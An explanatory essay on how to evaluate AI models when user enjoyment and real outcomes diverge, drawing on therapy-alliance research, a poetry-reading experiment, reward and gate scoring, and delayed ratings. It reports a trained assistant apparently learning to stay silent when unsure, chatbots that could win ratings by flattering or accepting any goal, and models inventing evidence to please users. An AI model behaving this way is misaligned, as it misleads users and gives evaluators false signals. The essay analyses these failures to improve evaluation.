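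In creative work, people may care about doing the work themselves. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which writers felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI, and other research in which AI improved people's results but reduced their motivation to do the task for its own sake. An evaluator who graded only the text of a wedding speech would favour an assistant that wrote all of it.

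### Pleasure that people later regret

Suppose a man plays a story game with a chatbot until three in the morning and rates it 9 out of 10. The next day he is exhausted at work and wishes he had stopped at midnight. The 9 was still an accurate report of how the game felt, but he gave it before he felt the effects of staying up late.

He makes the later judgment with more knowledge of the consequences, but that doesn't necessarily make it the true one. It depends on memory, which can give too much weight to how the evening ended. People can also regret a pleasant evening because a friend made fun of them for talking to a chatbot.

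The early rating is better evidence of how the interaction felt, and the later one of whether it was worth it. An evaluator of a game or a companion app needs both. Regret should count most against a product that helped cause it, for example by making users feel guilty about leaving or hiding something they would have wanted to know. If the man knew the time and kept playing because he loved the game, his regret is more about how late he played than about the game itself.

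### The working alliance in psychotherapy

A participant's experience can also predict a result that matters more than the experience itself. The best-studied case is the working alliance in psychotherapy, or how well therapist and patient work together. The psychologist Bordin's widely used definition includes agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy and a personal bond. Patients rate statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on", so a high score requires more than liking the therapist.

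*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, which means alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. If alliance and outcome were both normally distributed, a patient with an above-average alliance would have a 59% chance of an above-average outcome, compared with 41% for a patient with a below-average alliance.

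After Flückiger and colleagues adjusted for differences between studies, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 when patients reported the outcome themselves and 0.22 when independent observers judged it. Patients' tendency to rate everything generously therefore can't explain the whole link. Alliance in the first five sessions also predicted the outcome (0.22), though less well than alliance near the end (0.30).

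Researchers disagree about whether a good alliance between patient and therapist causes improvement. Patients who are already getting better may come to like their therapist, and people who form good relationships may recover more easily anyway. Researchers can't ethically settle this by assigning patients to bad relationships. In studies that adjusted for patients' initial condition and early progress, the average correlation between alliance and outcome fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, but those studies couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured.

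Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, compared each patient with themselves, using data on 5,350 people from 17 studies. Sessions with a better alliance than usual for that patient came before a drop in symptoms, and lower symptoms also came before a better alliance. Stable differences between patients can't explain this pattern, but a third factor that changes from week to week, such as a new job, could.

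The link may not hold for every disorder. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reviews studies of a treatment in which patients deliberately face what they fear. The recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most often found no effect of alliance on symptoms. In three others, the alliance helped only to the extent that patients did their exposure exercises. In those cases, a good relationship could still have contributed to improvement by making patients more willing to do exercises that are unpleasant but effective.

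*Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* (Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct attempt to establish a cause. It reanalysed a trial that randomly assigned 308 people with psychosis to cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling or routine care alone. Patients' backgrounds, such as their education and the severity of their illness, helped predict how many sessions they attended and how good the alliance became. If background affects the benefit of therapy only through attendance and the alliance, comparing treated and untreated patients across different backgrounds shows what the alliance contributes.

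On an alliance scale from 0 to 7, each extra session lowered the symptom score by 2.9 points at the top of the scale and raised it by 7.7 points at the bottom. Their model assumes a straight line between these ends, so the effect of one session is

change in symptoms = 7.7 − 1.5 × alliance

By this estimate, therapy helped patients whose alliance score was above about 5 and harmed the others. The estimate for the worst alliance is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 14.5 points, and 45% of the treated patients had no alliance score. The key assumption is also open to doubt, because better-educated patients might get more out of each session for some other reason, such as finding the written exercises easier.

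Evidence on remote therapy is a closer guide to what might happen with chatbots. Across 23 samples of people treated by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, reports significant correlations between alliance and improvement for 8 of 13 programmes. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* found mixed results across five studies. In one of them, the alliance predicted improvement when patients combined an app with therapy sessions but not when they had sessions alone.

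These results don't justify using alliance ratings to choose between therapy chatbots. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings could get them by accepting whatever goal a patient proposes. A good therapist often negotiates the goal and may have to say that the patient's plan will make things worse. Before relying on alliance ratings, a developer should check that chatbots with higher early ratings also produce larger improvements months later, as judged by an independent clinician.

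### Reading poems with AI interpretations

Zhi and colleagues measured both enjoyment and performance in a randomized experiment. They paid 400 people to read three poems, one of them "Theme for English B" by Langston Hughes. For each poem, readers picked out a striking phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explained the effect of each. Some worked alone, some saw one interpretation by GPT-4o under the poem, and some could consult three. Two trained graders scored the explanations.

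| Average score | Alone | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interpretation (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Enjoyment of the poem (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.91 | 5.36 |
| Confidence in interpreting it (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.92 | 5.33 |

Both kinds of help improved the interpretations, but only the single interpretation made reading more enjoyable. The small drops in enjoyment and confidence with three interpretations could be due to chance. An evaluator who measured only quality would have seen that AI help works but missed the main difference between the two designs. Here the evaluator doesn't need to decide how to weigh enjoyment against quality, because the single interpretation did better in every row.

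Only readers who had never taken a college humanities course enjoyed the poems more with help. Having three interpretations available made the other readers less confident. One participant who had three wrote, "I just couldn't compete".

Some readers who saw one interpretation copied it, and 15.4% of that group's answers matched the AI's text completely. These answers had the highest average quality (3.56), but the people who gave them reported the least enjoyment in their group (4.96). Copying may have spoiled the poem for them, or people who were bored may have copied to finish sooner. Either way, the graders were scoring GPT-4o's work. Without these answers, the group's average quality would be about 2.32, so most of the improvement over reading alone doesn't come from wholesale copying.

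Participants reported how much they enjoyed the poem, not the assistant. This is a good choice when people value the activity itself, because someone can be impressed by an AI interpretation and still enjoy the poem less. But the participants had come to earn money, and people who read poems for pleasure might react differently.

### Weighted sums

In the poetry study, one design was best on every measure. When no system is best on all of them, an evaluator needs a rule for combining the measures. The simplest is a weighted sum, like the index that Imai and colleagues built from quality and effort. The weights make the trade-off explicit. For example, if satisfaction and success are both scored from 0 to 10 and weighted equally, one extra point of satisfaction makes up for a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. The drawback is that a system can make many errors and still score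 well if users like it enough.

The choice of weights can have side effects too. In Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, an AI assistant watches a simulated user cook, do housework or change phone settings, and gives advice along the way. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the cooking tasks with this reward:

reward = success + 0.30 × error prevented − 0.02 × false warnings − 0.05 × length

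Success and error prevention each count as 1 or 0, the number of false warnings is capped at 15, and length runs from 0 to 1. A successful session therefore scores at least 0.65 and a failed one at most 0.30, so a short session can't make up for a ruined dish. After training, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 42.2%, but the share of the user's mistakes that the assistant detected fell from 49.0% to 34.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned from this reward to stay silent when unsure. The test used only 30 scenarios, so both changes are uncertain.

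### Gates

A gate sets the score to zero if an interaction fails an essential check. Zheng and colleagues use one to score an assistant's advice. Two AI judges with access to what really happened in the kitchen check each response for five qualities. If all five apply, the score is the share that the response passes, but any factual error makes it zero. Suppose an assistant's instruction to serve a burger is short, relevant, usable and respectful of the user's wishes, but wrongly states that the meat is cooked. The response would score 0.8 without the gate and 0 with it.

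The gate can change which assistant comes first, as the cooking results show.

| Responses that pass | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 69.3% | 83.5% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 83.5% |
| Usable advice | 75.3% | 65.5% |
| Respect for the user's intentions | 83.8% | 66.2% |
| Conciseness | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Plain average of the five | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Score with the gate | 66.0 | 73.4 |

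The plain average only approximates the score without a gate, because some qualities don't apply to every response. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 leads by about 4 points on the plain average but trails by about 7 with the gate. It also helped users finish more dishes on time (57.1% compared with 46.4%), so a gate on individual statements can favour an assistant whose users get less done.

To check the gated score against people's experience, the researchers had 45 participants play the cooking game with three unnamed assistants and rank them. When a participant preferred one assistant to another, the preferred one also had the higher score 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the score as a whole reflects what these players liked, but it doesn't show that the gate made the score match their preferences better.

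A gate is meant to overrule people when they like an answer whose errors they can't see, so agreement with their preferences is also an odd test of it. In a cooking game, players can often notice bad advice because it spoils the dish within minutes. But if an evaluator used a gate for tax advice, lower agreement with users might mean that the gate was working.

A strict gate treats all errors alike, failing a response for naming the wrong shelf just as it would for calling raw chicken cooked. An evaluator may therefore want to reserve the gate for errors that can do real harm. The gate can also be easy to pass. In the cooking tasks, a weak model called StreamingVLM passed the factual check more often than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.9%), although only 6.6% of StreamingVLM's responses were relevant, so an evaluator still needs to score the responses that pass.

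### Separate reporting

An evaluator can also keep the measures separate. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) tested whether assistants can learn how a person likes work done, using 66 cases from the real conversations of two knowledge workers. One worker had asked for a product analysis to focus on who uses the product and how, then weeks later asked about another product without repeating that preference. An AI judge gave each new answer a score from 0 to 2 for how well it followed the person's preference, and separately flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

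When the models could see the earlier conversation, their preference scores rose by 0.20 points on average, but the share of answers with invented evidence also rose, from 5.8% to 10.1%. An instruction that summarised the preference had similar effects (0.24 points and 10.4%). In the two flagged examples that Yang and Liu describe, the person liked specific evidence, and the model supplied evidence that the material didn't support.

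Separate figures also show that the trade-off differed between models. With the summarised preference, both models followed the preference better, but severe failures of all kinds rose from 13.6% to 22.7% for Qwen-Max and fell from 23.5% to 19.7% for GPT-4o. A combined score might have improved for both. The users didn't rate these answers, and two people are too few to show how common the problem is.

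The weakness of reporting experience and outcomes separately is that someone still has to weigh one against the other. A company can advertise whichever figure looks better, and a team that has to release one version must still decide how much invented evidence to accept.

### One comparison, three methods

Suppose two assistants, A and B, help people claim compensation for delayed trains. An expert checks whether each claim is correct, and users rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. A sounds equally confident whether the claim is right or wrong. B tells the user when it can't complete a claim.

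| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 70% | 80% |
| Satisfaction right away, correct claims | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Satisfaction right away, failed claims | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Satisfaction right away, all users | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Satisfaction a month later, all users | 6.9 | 7.6 |

With immediate ratings and equal weights, the weighted sum chooses A:

A: (7.0 + 8.8) / 2 = 7.9

B: (8.0 + 7.4) / 2 = 7.7

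B would win if success had a weight of more than about 58%.

A gate gives failed claims a score of zero and counts satisfaction only for correct ones:

A: 0.7 × 8.8 = 6.2

B: 0.8 × 8.2 = 6.6

This ranks B higher, because A no longer gets credit for pleasing people whose claims were wrong. Reporting accuracy and preference separately shows that B is right more often and that people like A more, but it leaves the choice between them to the decision-maker.

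A month later, the railway has rejected A's faulty claims, and those users have lowered their ratings to 3.0. B's unsuccessful users had time to apply another way. B now leads on both success and satisfaction, so it has the higher weighted sum whatever the weights, and reporting the two measures separately shows no conflict. If the assistants offered comfort instead of help with claims, there might be nothing for the railway to reject, and A's higher initial ratings would be a good reason to choose A.

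### How to collect delayed ratings

To compare delayed ratings fairly, an evaluator should assign people to the assistants at random and survey everyone twice. The second survey should come when the consequences are likely to be known, perhaps after a week for a recipe and a year for a career change. It should cover whether the help was worth it, since the first survey already recorded how it felt. Including a frozen reference model in both surveys would show whether people's standards had changed between them.

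The people who don't answer the second survey are the biggest problem. In the example, A's users with correct claims gave it 8.6 after a month. If only half of those with faulty claims answered, A's average would rise from 6.9 to

(0.70 × 8.6 + 0.15 × 3.0) / 0.85 = 7.6

which is the same as B's. Evaluators should therefore also contact people who have stopped using the product and report how many answered in each group.

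Waiting helps only if people find out what went wrong, and users of a flattering chatbot may never find out. An independent check can catch the error on the first day if the evaluator has the facts.
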